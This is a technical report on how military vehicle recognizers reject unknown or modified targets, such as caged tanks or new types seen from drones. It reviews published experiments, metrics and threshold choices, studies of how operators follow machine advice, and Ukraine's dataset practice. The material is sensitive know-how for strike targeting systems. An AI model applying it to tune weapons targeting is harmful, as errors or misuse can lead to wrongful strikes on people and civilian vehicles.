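Here p is a softmax score, ‖f‖ is the length of the feature list (the square root of the sum of its squares), ξ is a target length and λ sets the weight of the length penalty. The first term for a stand-in is lowest when all the types get the same score. The second term pushes a stand-in's features toward zero and penalizes listed vehicles whose feature length is below ξ. If ξ is 50, a listed vehicle with a feature length of 30 gets a penalty of 400λ, and a stand-in with a feature length of 10 gets 100λ. In use, the recognizer rejects images whose feature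 length is short.

The method works only if the network also gives short features to vehicles unlike any of the stand-ins used in training, because the stand-ins are not the types the recognizer will meet in war. For example, a recognizer trained to reject buses and tractors has had little training in rejecting an unlisted tank.

An ensemble averages the scores of several networks trained from different random starting points. The networks usually give familiar images the same label, because they learned from the same training images, but may label unfamiliar ones differently. If one network gives a high score to "T-72", another to "BMP-2" and a third to "truck", no label has a high average score, and the recognizer can answer "unknown". The method works only if the networks make different mistakes.

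### The Air Force Research Laboratory test

Radar researchers use the term "confuser" for a vehicle that the recognizer should reject. In 2006 Casasent and Nehemiah tested how well filters that compare an image with a stored pattern could reject confusers in MSTAR images. In 2022 Safaei and colleagues, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Army Research Laboratory, added yes-or-no classifiers for the known types to an ordinary recognizer. They reported better results on the DSIAC images than earlier open-set methods had achieved.

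In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) later tested the Objectosphere loss together with ensembles on real MSTAR radar images and simulated images of vehicles. They chose ten vehicle types as targets to name and three as stand-in unknowns for training. The remaining types appeared only in the test.

They trained the networks on simulated images plus six different amounts of real ones, from 0 to 250. For each amount, they trained 25 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and tested them on the remaining real images. The ensemble averaged the 25 networks' raw outputs to name the vehicle, and averaged their feature lengths to decide whether to reject it. In a second version, a small extra network learned to combine the 25 sets of outputs.

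| Networks | Real training images | AUROC | Accuracy on the ten target types, with no rejection | Accuracy on all vehicles, with "unknown" as an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.823 | 43.2% | 41.2% |
| 25, averaged | 0 | 0.797 | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| 25, extra network | 0 | 0.813 | 32.5% | 39.4% |
| 1 | 250 | 0.912 | 86.2% | 71.0% |
| 25, averaged | 250 | 0.952 | 92.2% | 74.0% |
| 25, extra network | 250 | 0.951 | 91.8% | 76.3% |

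With 250 real images, averaging 25 networks raised the AUROC from 0.912 to 0.952, but when the system also had to apply a cut-off and give an answer, about a quarter of its answers were still wrong. Flynn and colleagues attribute much of this to confusers that passed the cut-off and were labeled as one of two particular targets. The paper identifies types only by number, so a reader can't tell whether the confusers looked like those two targets.

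The researchers took the cut-off from the curve of true and false positive rates and do not mention using separate images to choose it. If they chose it on the test images, even 74% is optimistic.

When trained only on simulated images, the averaged ensemble did worse than a single network on every measure. The paper's text says averaging improved the AUROC for every amount of real data, but its results table shows a drop from 0.823 to 0.797 with no real data. The single network strongly favored several types. If all 25 networks learned similar biases from the same images, averaging could not cancel them.

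An army that has a 3D model of an enemy vehicle but no radar images of it is in a similar position. The test suggests that a few real images would help the army more than a larger ensemble. But those 250 images came from the same measurement campaign as the test images, so images from another radar or terrain might help less.

### Results that depend on the held-out types

A test of rejection has to treat some vehicle types as unknown, and which types are chosen can change the result more than the choice of method. Lee and Kim tried five ways of dividing the ten MSTAR types into known and unknown, using a quarter of the usual training images. They tested OpenMax and the Mahalanobis distance both on the network's ordinary features and on the differences left after subtracting the features of training images from those of the new vehicle. They reasoned that subtraction would cancel some of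 the background that radar images have in common.

| Known types | Mahalanobis, ordinary features | Mahalanobis, differences | OpenMax, ordinary features | OpenMax, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 | 0.910 | 0.869 | 0.742 | 0.831 |
| D7 bulldozer, T-62, T-72, ZIL-131 truck, ZSU-23-4 | 0.449 | 0.631 | 0.615 | 0.650 |
| 2S1, BRDM-2, BTR-60, T-62, T-72 | 0.716 | 0.811 | 0.636 | 0.832 |
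| All except 2S1, BMP-2 and BTR-70 | 0.463 | 0.871 | 0.615 | 0.871 |
| 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2 | 0.918 | 0.944 | 0.882 | 0.907 |

With ordinary features, the Mahalanobis distance gave AUROC values from 0.918 down to 0.449, which is worse than guessing. Using differences helped in most cases, but neither method got above 0.65 when the known types were the bulldozer, the two tanks, the truck and the anti-aircraft vehicle.

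A method with a good AUROC can still reject few unknown vehicles. With all the training images and the known types in the first row, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.929, but it rejected only 9% of the unlisted vehicles at the preset cut-off.

In *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023), Inkawhich, of the Air Force Research Laboratory, tested how well a recognizer could do with very few labeled images. A network first learned general features from about 100,000 unlabeled radar images, 90% of them of ships and none of MSTAR vehicles. A small classifier then learned seven MSTAR types from 1 to 25 labeled images of each, and the other three types served as unknowns. Inkawhich averaged the results over 250 runs, picking the seven known types at random each time.

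In one version, the ship collection also served as stand-in unknowns. Training rewarded the classifier for giving every type the same score on these images, as the first term of the Objectosphere loss does. The recognizer then rejected images whose highest softmax score, calculated at a high temperature, was low. The table gives the AUROC for 25 labeled images per type.

| Unknown images in the test | Without stand-ins | With stand-ins |
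|---|---|---|
| Three held-out MSTAR types | 0.817 | 0.840 |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 0.683 | 0.973 |
| Simulated vehicles on medium terrain | 0.612 | 0.936 |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 0.525 | 0.872 |
| Random noise | 0.213 | 0.995 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.222 | 0.958 |

Without stand-ins, the recognizer was usually more confident about random noise than about a real vehicle on its list. Training with stand-ins almost eliminated this problem but raised the AUROC for held-out military vehicles by only 0.023. A product's rejection of noise, digits or ships in a demonstration is therefore little evidence that it would reject an unlisted tank. The simulated vehicles may also have been easy to reject because they looked simulated, not because their types were new.

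The number of labeled images mattered more. With stand-ins, the AUROC for held-out MSTAR types rose from 0.560 with one image per type to 0.672 with five, 0.762 with ten and 0.840 with 25. A recognizer that has learned a new enemy vehicle from a few photographs may therefore be poor both at naming it and at rejecting similar vehicles.

### Easy and hard unknowns

An unknown type is easy to recognize as unknown if it looks very different from every known type, and hard if it closely resembles one. The Semantic Shift Benchmark, a set of tests for open-set recognition, covers both cases with photographs of birds, cars and aircraft. It divides the types left out of training into easy and hard groups by their similarity to the known types. In *SpHOR*, Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025) compared several methods on this benchmark, all using networks that started from general training.

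| Method | Birds, easy / hard | Cars, easy / hard | Aircraft, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest raw output, standard training | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.74 |
| Reciprocal points | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.85 / 0.76 | 0.86 / 0.75 |
| Largest raw output, SpHOR training | 0.92 / 0.83 | 0.94 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.81 |

The figures are again AUROC values. SpHOR, the researchers' own method, trains the features before the classifier. It pushes the features of different types toward directions at right angles to one another. It also trains on blends of two images with blended labels, so that the network learns to place ambiguous images between the types. This improved the results considerably, but AUROC was still about 0.1 lower for hard unknowns than for easy ones. With hard aircraft, SpHOR rated the known aircraft as less familiar than the unknown one in about 19 of every 100 pairs.

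Bahavan and colleagues describe the problem as a familiarity trap, in which a network relies on features that several types share. A network that recognizes a T-72 mainly by its low hull, round turret and long gun could mistake a T-90 for one, because a T-90 has all three.

They also cite an earlier finding that networks which name the known types more accurately are usually better at separating unknown ones. In their own tests on birds, however, a network trained by another method named only 78% of the known species correctly, compared with 85% for the standard network, but had the higher AUROC on easy unknowns, 0.89 against 0.83. A supplier's accuracy figure for listed types therefore can't replace a test of how well the recognizer rejects unlisted ones.

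For a recognizer trained only on the T-72 and BMP-2, a farm tractor is easy to label "unknown" and a T-90 is hard. A new version of the T-72 is harder still, because it may keep the old hull and wheels and differ only in its sight and armor. At drone resolution, those differences may cover only a few pixels. Crews can make larger changes themselves, so an old T-72 with reactive armor bricks welded all over its turret may look less like the training images than a new version does.

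The army's classification rules determine whether a recognizer should label a new version of the T-72 "T-72" or "unknown." The image doesn't contain those rules, so a method that only measures how unfamiliar a vehicle looks can't apply them.

### A cage can look newer than a new type

Inkawhich measured this conflict using a new viewing angle instead of a cage. The classifier learned vehicles from images taken at an elevation angle of 17 degrees. Known vehicles mostly scored higher than the held-out types at 15 degrees, but about as low at 30 degrees. A cut-off strict enough to reject the held-out types would also have rejected most of the known vehicles at 30 degrees, and one that accepted those vehicles would have accepted many of the held-out types. In a separate test at 30 degrees, with four types and 25 images of each, the same approach still identified 81% of the vehicles correctly,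 so rejecting low scores would discard many correct identifications.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's 2025 results fit the same pattern. When the networks were trained only on simulated images, the known vehicles in the test looked unlike their training images, and the averaged ensemble had an AUROC of 0.797. After training on 250 real images, its AUROC was 0.952. Part of the gain may come from real images of the stand-in unknowns, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of familiar-looking targets.

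A small example shows why training on caged tanks moves the problem without removing it. Suppose a recognizer uses the Mahalanobis distance with two independent features, hull shape and roof appearance. When it is trained only on bare T-72s, both features have a standard deviation of 1. Adding caged T-72s to the training data raises the standard deviation of the roof feature to 5. For simplicity, the average stays the same.

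| Vehicle | Difference in hull | Difference in roof | Distance after training on bare tanks | Distance after training on caged tanks too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caged T-72 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| New type with a different hull | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| New type with a different turret roof | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Before the change, with a cut-off of 3, the recognizer wrongly rejects the caged T-72 and wrongly accepts the new type with a different hull. After the change, with a cut-off of 1.5, it gets both right. But because it has learned that roofs vary, it now accepts the new type with a different turret roof, which it rejected before. This error matters for drones, which mostly see a tank's roof.

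A tester should measure how often a recognizer answers "unknown" for four groups: known and new vehicle types, each with and without cages or nets. Suppose it answers "unknown" for 5 of 100 bare known vehicles, 70 of 100 bare new types and 60 of 100 caged known vehicles. It would look useful in a test with only bare vehicles, but its "unknown" answer barely distinguishes a caged known vehicle from a bare new type.

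### CoLOR and its two conditions

Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, point out that most guarantees for open-set recognition assume the known classes don't change between training and use. Their method, CoLOR (Constrained Learning for Open-set Recognition), is meant for cases where the known classes change and new ones appear at the same time.

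CoLOR needs labeled training images and a batch of unlabeled images from the new conditions. The network learns to classify the known classes and to flag images in the batch as new. It has several novelty outputs, each trained to flag a different share of the batch and as few training images as possible. The researchers keep the output that flags the most images in the batch while flagging no more than 1% of a separate set of images from the training conditions. This rule makes a new class easy to flag, because nothing in training resembles it. A changed image of a known class is harder to flag if it still resembles some training images, because flagging it tends to mean flagging those images too.

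The test used photographs of places, with indoor scenes as known classes and outdoor scenes as new ones. The known classes were changed by altering the mix of subtypes within each. Images from the new classes made up about 7% of the batch. The table gives both AUROC and the average precision of the "new" flags. Guessing would score about 0.07 on average precision.

| Method | AUROC, known classes unchanged | AUROC, known classes changed | Average precision, unchanged | Average precision, changed |
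|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that separates the batch from the training images | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Reciprocal points | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| CoLOR | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The simple classifier was perfect until the known classes changed, then lost about half its average precision. CoLOR kept most of its precision, but its advantage was much smaller elsewhere. On CIFAR100, a set of small images, with a network that had no earlier training, CoLOR's AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.76 for reciprocal points.

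The mathematical guarantee holds under two conditions. Some model of the kind in use must be able to separate the new classes perfectly from the known ones, and the changed images of known classes must fall within the range of the training images. Chaudhari and colleagues call these conditions intuitive and expect them to hold at least approximately in many problems. They also prove that weaker conditions, which are sufficient for simpler changes, are not enough here, because every method would then do no better than chance in some cases.

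Caged tanks can break both conditions. Suppose the training images contain no cages, and the batch from the front has 80 bare T-72s, 12 caged T-72s and 8 bare tanks of a new type. The network can flag all 20 unfamiliar vehicles as unknown without flagging any training images. The rule rewards this, even though 12 of the 20 flags are wrong. The batch has no labels, and it would contain the same images if the caged vehicles really were a new type, so more images from the same front would not help.

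Adding caged T-72s to the training images restores the range condition, provided the cages resemble those in the batch. Whether the separability condition holds depends on what the sensor records. A bare T-90 may differ enough from a bare T-72 to be separable, but when both are under closed metal shells, their images from above can be nearly the same, and no method can separate types whose images are identical.

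A tester can check whether two vehicle types can be told apart by training a network on labeled images of both, with the same coverings and from the same angles. If the network can't distinguish them, a recognizer that has never seen one of them can't be expected to reject it reliably. Success is weaker evidence that the recognizer can reject the unseen type, because the network had an easier task, with labeled examples of both. Testers need their own photographs to run this check on T-64s or T-80s, because the common public image sets contain neither.

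Needing a batch of images is another practical obstacle. An analyst with a day's drone footage could collect one, but software that has to classify the first vehicle it detects could not. The experiments also included no military vehicles, and they changed the mix of familiar subtypes, which is a milder change than adding a steel shell that appears in no training image.

### Vision-language models and open lists of names

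A vision-language model can give a vehicle a name that isn't on a predefined list. Ranasinghe and colleagues had a detector search only for "vehicle", then used vision-language models to name what it found. One prompt let the model name the vehicle freely, and another had it choose from a list of types that ended with "novel".

At 1 kilometer, GPT-4o's accuracy over all vehicles was 67.2% with free naming and 69.3% with the list. The study doesn't report how often "novel" was right, so these figures don't measure rejection. The list seems to have included every type in the military test images, and if so, "novel" was never the correct answer. A proper test would remove one type at a time from the list, then count how often the model chose "novel" for the removed type and how often it wrongly chose "novel" for the remaining types.

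An open vocabulary also allows new kinds of error. In a simulated image with rain, GPT-4o labeled a tank "boat", and its explanation cited a curved hull and the water around it. A closed-set recognizer for land vehicles could not have made that mistake. An operator might notice the error at once, but a program that counts only armored vehicles would leave the tank out of its total.

ZOC, a method built on the vision-language model CLIP, makes the open list automatically. A text generator proposes words for the image, and if CLIP scores these words as a better fit than the names of the known classes, the image counts as new. In the experiment on indoor and outdoor scenes, ZOC had an AUROC of 0.82 whether or not the known classes changed, because it hadn't trained on the original images. CoLOR scored higher in both conditions, and ZOC's average precision was only about 0.22.

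For military vehicles, the words the generator proposes may be too general to help. "Tank" describes a T-72, a T-90 and a Leopard 2 equally well, so a hard unknown can match a listed name as closely as it matches any proposed word.

### What researchers have not tried on combat images

None of these military experiments used images from combat. The radar tests used MSTAR vehicles and simulations, and Ranasinghe and colleagues used the staged DSIAC recordings and a desert simulator. Alblas and colleagues used 289 vehicle images from Ukraine, but they tested how well vehicles were named, not whether unknown ones were rejected. Armies and companies may have run rejection tests on combat images without publishing them.

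In a first test on the Ukrainian images, a tester could remove one class, such as self-propelled guns, from the recognizer's list and measure how often the system rejected those vehicles and how often it wrongly rejected the others. Repeating this for each class would show the kind of variation in results that Lee and Kim found, and the tester should report the worst result beside the average. The three videos need separate scores because a recognizer could reject almost everything in the low-quality one as unfamiliar.

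Removing the T-80 from the final training photographs doesn't make it new to a network that started from a general model trained on web photographs, because those probably include T-80s. Chaudhari and colleagues raise the same problem with models whose original training images are not public. The tester can reduce this risk by using vehicle types that first appeared in public after the general model's training images were collected, and by photographing them with and without the cages and nets then in use.

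## Choosing the rejection threshold and handling flagged vehicles

An unfamiliarity score only ranks vehicles, so someone still has to choose the rejection threshold and decide what happens to the vehicles it flags. Two armies could use the same recognizer, with the same AUROC, and get very different results because they chose different thresholds or met a different mix of vehicles.

### What AUROC leaves open

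AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a method that gave every known vehicle 0.50 and every unknown one 0.51 would have a perfect AUROC of 1. But the cut-off would have to sit in the narrow gap between them, and a slight change in the light could push the scores of known vehicles across it. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) criticizes researchers for comparing methods with little regard for the threshold, and proposes a measure that penalizes methods whose scores for known and unknown images lie close together.

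AUROC also does not measure whether accepted vehicles are named correctly, so a recognizer can score well while misidentifying half of the T-72s it accepts. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) therefore "vigorously discourage[s]" using AUROC to judge open-set systems. It instead uses the correct classification rate, the share of known images that the system both accepts and names correctly, at each rate of wrongly accepted unknowns.

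### An invented example

Suppose a sensor observes 1,000 vehicles: 700 of known types without cages or nets, 250 of known types with them, and 50 of new types. These numbers and the acceptance rates below are invented.

| Vehicles | Number | Accepted, strict cut-off | Flagged | Accepted, looser cut-off | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain known | 700 | 95% | 35 | 98% | 14 |
| Modified known | 250 | 60% | 100 | 80% | 50 |
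| New types | 50 | 30% | 35 | 50% | 25 |
| All | 1,000 | | 170 | | 89 |

The strict cut-off lets 15 new types through, and the looser one lets 25 through. With either, most of the flagged vehicles are known types, because modified vehicles are common and look unfamiliar. New types make up 21% of the strict cut-off's flags and 28% of the looser one's.

The strict cut-off catches 10 more new types but also flags 71 more known vehicles, so it is the better choice if missing one new type does more harm than about seven needless checks. An analyst counting vehicles might decide that it doesn't. If the new types could include ambulances and the output could lead to an attack, the strict cut-off is much easier to defend.

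The recognizer can also give accepted vehicles the wrong name. If it correctly names 98% of the accepted plain vehicles and 80% of the accepted modified ones, the strict cut-off results in 58 wrong names among 830 accepted vehicles. Of those 58 vehicles, 43 are known types and 15 are new ones.

In their Air Force Research Laboratory test, Flynn and colleagues chose the cut-off with the largest difference between the percentages of unknown and known vehicles flagged. This rule doesn't account for the mix of vehicles or how serious each kind of error is. In the example, the difference is 56 points for the strict cut-off and 43 for the looser one, so the rule selects the strict one. It would still do so if only 5 of the 1,000 vehicles were new types, even though the system would then flag about 145 vehicles to catch three or four new ones.

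A measure closer to an operator's experience is the share of alerts that are right when the cut-off catches 90% of the unknown images. *Open-Set Likelihood Maximization for Few-Shot Learning* (2023) uses it on tests in which half of the images are unknown, so guessing scores 50%. A method scoring 75% on such a test would wrongly flag 30% of the known images. At the same rates, it would flag 45 vehicles of new types and 285 known vehicles among the 1,000, so only 14% of its alerts would be right.

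### When modified vehicles become more common

Now suppose the number of modified vehicles doubles to 500, the number of plain ones falls to 450, and the 50 new types and both cut-offs stay the same.

| | Strict, before | Strict, after | Looser, before | Looser, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles flagged | 170 | 258 | 89 | 134 |
| New types among them | 35 | 35 | 25 | 25 |
| Share of flags that are new types | 21% | 14% | 28% | 19% |

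The strict cut-off now produces 50% more flags but catches no more new types. Compared with the looser cut-off, it produces about 11 needless flags for each additional new type it catches, instead of 7. If a unit loosened the cut-off to bring the flags back to 170, it would miss about 22 new types instead of 15.

The overall AUROC also depends on the share of modified vehicles, even if the recognizer stays the same, because it is an average of the AUROCs against plain and modified vehicles, weighted by their numbers. If the AUROC is 0.93 against plain vehicles and 0.70 against modified ones, the overall AUROC falls from 0.87 to 0.81 when the share of modified vehicles rises from about a quarter to about half. A supplier's AUROC therefore means little unless the supplier also reports the share of modified vehicles in the test.

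### Why a fixed cut-off drifts

Developers usually set the cut-off on held-out images, for example to accept 95% of known vehicles. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) advises using many images, with confidence bounds to account for chance. If a recognizer accepts 95 of 100 held-out images, its true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. If it accepts 950 of 1,000, the range narrows to 93–96%. These ranges apply only while the vehicles look like those in the held-out images.

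The same paper lists reweighting as a remedy for changed conditions. If a tenth of the held-out images show caged vehicles and half of the vehicles at the front now have cages, the developer can give the caged images more weight when resetting the threshold. This doesn't work if none of the held-out images show cages.

Retraining also shifts the useful cut-off because it changes the scale of the scores. In the earlier Mahalanobis distance example, adding caged tanks to the training data moved it from 3 to 1.5. Keeping the old number after updating the network therefore amounts to using a new, untested cut-off.

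Changed images don't always lead to more flags. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) found that existing methods correctly rejected unfamiliar images near the boundary between two known classes, but confidently accepted those far from any boundary as members of a known class. The paper suggests combining a check for ambiguity with a check for novelty. The first would flag a vehicle that could be a T-62 or a T-72, and the second would flag one unlike any known class.

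A change in the flag rate is still a useful warning. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calculates how low the share of accepted images can fall by chance and treats a lower share as evidence that the images have changed. In the example, the strict cut-off would flag about 34 of every 200 vehicles before the change and 52 after it, a larger rise than chance would normally produce.

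An operator can't tell from the rate alone what changed. If new types rose from 50 to 185, replacing plain vehicles, and modified ones stayed at 250, the strict cut-off would also flag 258 vehicles, but it would let about 55 new types through instead of 15. An operator who assumed that the extra flags came from cages and loosened the cut-off would let even more new types through. Someone has to look at a sample of the flagged vehicles to tell the two situations apart.

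### What can follow a flag

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) traces the idea of withholding doubtful answers to 1970. The paper describes the usual form, in which the system passes a person the images it would probably misclassify. A system used in war has other options, some of which have to work when nobody can respond.

| Response to a flag | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
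| Hold: take no action and keep watching | Nobody acts on a doubtful name | The vehicle may leave or hide, and a drone uses up its battery; 100 of the 250 modified vehicles in the example would go on hold |
| Ask a person | A person can use context, such as the column in which the vehicle is driving | Needs a radio link, usable video and a free reviewer |
| Give a coarser class, such as "tank" | Keeps some information for counting or tracking | Doesn't settle the version or the side; an unlisted civilian vehicle may get a military-sounding class |
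| Proceed with the listed name | No delay | Cancels the flag, so all 50 new types get a wrong name instead of 15 |

A coarser class suits ambiguous vehicles better than novel ones. In the radar test by Camus and colleagues, merging the T-62 and T-72 into one class made nearly all the answers for the T-72 correct. But a broader label such as "tank" is still wrong for an unlisted farm tractor, so a tester should score the coarse answers on new types separately.

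The system can't ask a person about a flagged vehicle when jamming or terrain cuts the link. FPV drones often lose their video as they descend, which is when the operator would get the closest view. Testers should find out what the system does when it gets no reply. The cautious default is to hold fire. If the system attacks without a reply, jamming removes the human check.

Flags can also arrive faster than a reviewer can check them. Suppose the 1,000 vehicles pass in two hours and each flag takes one reviewer 30 seconds. With 170 flags, a new one arrives every 42 seconds and the reviewer keeps up. With 258, one arrives every 28 seconds, and about 18 are still waiting after two hours. By then, some of those vehicles have moved on. A supplier should therefore state how many flags per hour the system produces on the customer's mix of vehicles, and how long a person needs to review each one.

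Showing operators why a vehicle was flagged may shorten their review. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) gives the example of a fishing boat that a classifier scored 28% for "training ship", a largely civilian class, and 20% for "patrol boat", a military one. Heat maps showed that a harpoon had raised the military score and the rigging the civilian one, which would let an operator decide whether the boat was military or civilian. The example is only an illustration, and the paper reports no trial with operators. The boat was also clearly visible, whereas a tank under a net may not be.

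### How people use machine advice

A short search found no published experiment in which soldiers identified caged, netted or unlisted vehicles with a recognizer's help. The closest tests used aircraft, people or simulated targets.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. When the AI advice was wrong, cadets switched to it about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for young, university-educated members of the public, after adjustment for age, sex and experience with AI. The experiment can't show whether training or selection explains the difference.

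The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had undergone extensive testing. An earlier study of 9,000 adults by two of the same researchers, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), also found that people followed advice more often when the adviser's description inspired confidence. That is sensible if the tests resembled the present task, but people may trust a recognizer that passed its tests on clean vehicles just as much when it identifies a vehicle fitted with a cage.

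Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This rate may not show strong distrust. The cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, about as many as all their easier rounds with AI advice, so it probably includes rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to change.

Other military personnel were more reluctant to rely on software. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky (2026), who co-authored the study, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when a human intelligence officer, rather than software, had supplied the information, especially when many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the gap. The experiments measured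 willingness to approve a strike, so they don't show whether participants would have noticed a wrong identification.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian experiment in which 81 officer cadets watched videos and decided whether to shoot a person who might be a threat. Some videos had correct labels, some had incorrect ones and some had none. Blurring the video lowered the share of correct decisions from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels had no statistically significant effect with or without blurring. Only 27 cadets saw the blurred version, however, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

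Most errors involved an unusually shaped camera. In the statistical model of the clear videos, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% when a person in military clothing held a rifle and 32% when the same person held the camera. For the blurred videos, the chances were 87% and 20%. The cadets apparently mistook an unfamiliar object for the weapon they expected, much as a closed-set recognizer assigns an unlisted vehicle to a listed type. They also remained highly confident when wrong.

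Displaying the software's uncertainty doesn't reliably prevent such errors. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, asked US soldiers in virtual reality to tell friend from enemy by camouflage pattern. Without help, the soldiers were cautious about answering "enemy" when the pattern was unmixed. For distant targets, a display of the estimated threat removed this caution. Of their "enemy" answers, 18% were wrong with a plain box around the target and 33% were wrong when ten dots showed the estimate. The uncertainty ranges for these figures overlap, and only 29 soldiers remained in the analysis, but the result suggests people rely on the display when they can't see well.

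*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested an aid that was right 75% of the time in a simulated drone-management task. Explaining how the aid had reached its recommendation helped people use it, but showing its confidence did not. This fits the Israeli result and favors giving reviewers a reason for a flag, such as "turret not visible", rather than only a percentage.

The cut-off also affects the reviewer. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021), 70 adults searched sonar images for mines with an automated aid. When the researchers set the aid to raise many false alarms, participants found it harder to tell mines from other objects than without the aid. A strict cut-off that flags 258 vehicles to catch 35 new types could have a similar effect.

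Tiredness and haste add to the problem. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* found that tired participants looking for undersea threats became more confident in their false alarms. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants relied more on the software when they had less time. An acceptance test with rested reviewers and no time limit will therefore probably overstate how well reviewers correct the recognizer in use.

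### Does human authorization make the failure harmless?

Developers and officials often respond to doubts about recognizers by saying that a person authorizes every strike, as Ukrainian officials say of their drones. Human review does help with one kind of error. If the software labels a tractor "T-72", an operator with a clear view and enough time will probably notice. People can also recognize some disguises that defeat software, such as a turtle tank's shell.

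Authorization doesn't help with a vehicle that the operator never examines. If the software filters hours of footage and shows only the vehicles it considers military, the operator won't see an armored vehicle labeled "truck". *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a similar problem in medicine. Participants searching medical images missed far fewer growths when the software had marked the right place, but they relied too heavily on the marks. West Point's experiment could not measure this error, because the cadets never had to notice anything without advice.

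Failing to detect a vehicle can also lead to a wrongful strike. Suppose the software correctly labels a tank but draws no box around an ambulance under a net beside it. The operator may check the tank's label, find it correct, and authorize an attack without knowing that wounded people are next to it. An operator who watches the whole video is more likely to spot the ambulance than one who sees only a cropped image of the tank.

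Some new types also pass the cut-off. In the example, 15 of the 830 accepted vehicles are new types that the software gives a listed name, with no warning. If operators concentrate on flagged vehicles, as flags encourage them to do, these 15 get the least scrutiny. People can also overrule software that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this.

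Checking a random sample of accepted vehicles makes it less likely that new types go unnoticed. If a reviewer examines 100 of the 830 accepted vehicles, the sample has about an 85% chance of containing at least one of the 15 vehicles of new types. The reviewer must still recognize it, and should see the full frame without the name the software gave the vehicle.

A buyer who relies on human authorization should test the person and the software together. The same operators should judge comparable vehicles with the recognizer, without it, and with deliberately wrong names, under realistic time limits and video quality. Some scenes should contain vehicles that the software misses, including civilian ones close to a correctly named tank. The buyer should report results separately for flagged, accepted and missed vehicles, since an operator may correct errors well in one group and hardly at all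 in another.

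## Keeping training data and tests current as vehicles change

When a reviewer corrects the software's answer on an image, that image can help retrain the recognizer or test its next version, but it shouldn't do both. After a changed vehicle appears, people collect and label images of it, and developers retrain the recognizer, test it and send it out. By then, crews may have changed their vehicles again. A recognizer is therefore always somewhat out of date, and a buyer needs to know how far behind it is.

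### How Ukraine's defense ministry built its dataset

A CSIS study based on dozens of interviews gives the most detailed public account of this cycle, covering events up to December 2024. In 2022, volunteers who later became the defense ministry's Avengers team collected footage from fixed cameras along main roads and trained models to recognize Russian equipment. When Russian forces left northern Ukraine, their vehicles no longer drove freely past the cameras, and the models became much less useful. The team switched to drone video, in which the angle, resolution and apparent size of the vehicles varied. A model can therefore go out of date even if no crew has altered a vehicle.

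The team then wrote labeling rules, covering matters such as resolution and season, so that volunteers and companies would label images consistently. Vetted developers can train models on part of the resulting dataset inside the ministry's protected environment. A drone maker, for example, can request footage that matches its camera and flight altitude.

Ukrainian developers also moved from one general model to several small ones, each for a particular kind of footage. They told CSIS that the small models were much more accurate, although the study gives no test figures for the comparison. Using several models adds testing, because a unit with five models has to check all five when a new kind of cage appears.

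The ministry tests models on a separate validation set that includes examples of a given tank in different colors, under camouflage, in bushes and with anti-drone nets. This design is sound if the training and validation images come from different flights, places and dates, because a network can score far better in familiar scenes than in new ones, as Shaya's network did on radar images.

### How long the steps take

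Some of the best evidence on timing comes from fields other than vehicle recognition. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, identifies drones and missiles by their sound. ZIR makes a small computer and camera that let a drone recognize targets.

| Step | Evidence from Ukraine | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles change | First turtle tank on 8 April 2024, a closed version about a week later, similar shells on BMPs by the end of April and on MT-LBs by early May | Dated videos and photographs |
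| Collecting data | About a week to gather enough recordings of a new drone's sound | Developer's estimate, for sound only |
| Labeling | "Labor-intensive", with no duration given | Description |
| Retraining | Small models can be retrained "quickly" | Claim without a figure |
| Testing | No duration found | None |
| Sending out | Zvook updates its sensors remotely; fitting ZIR's kit to a new drone model takes several weeks to a month | Developers' descriptions |

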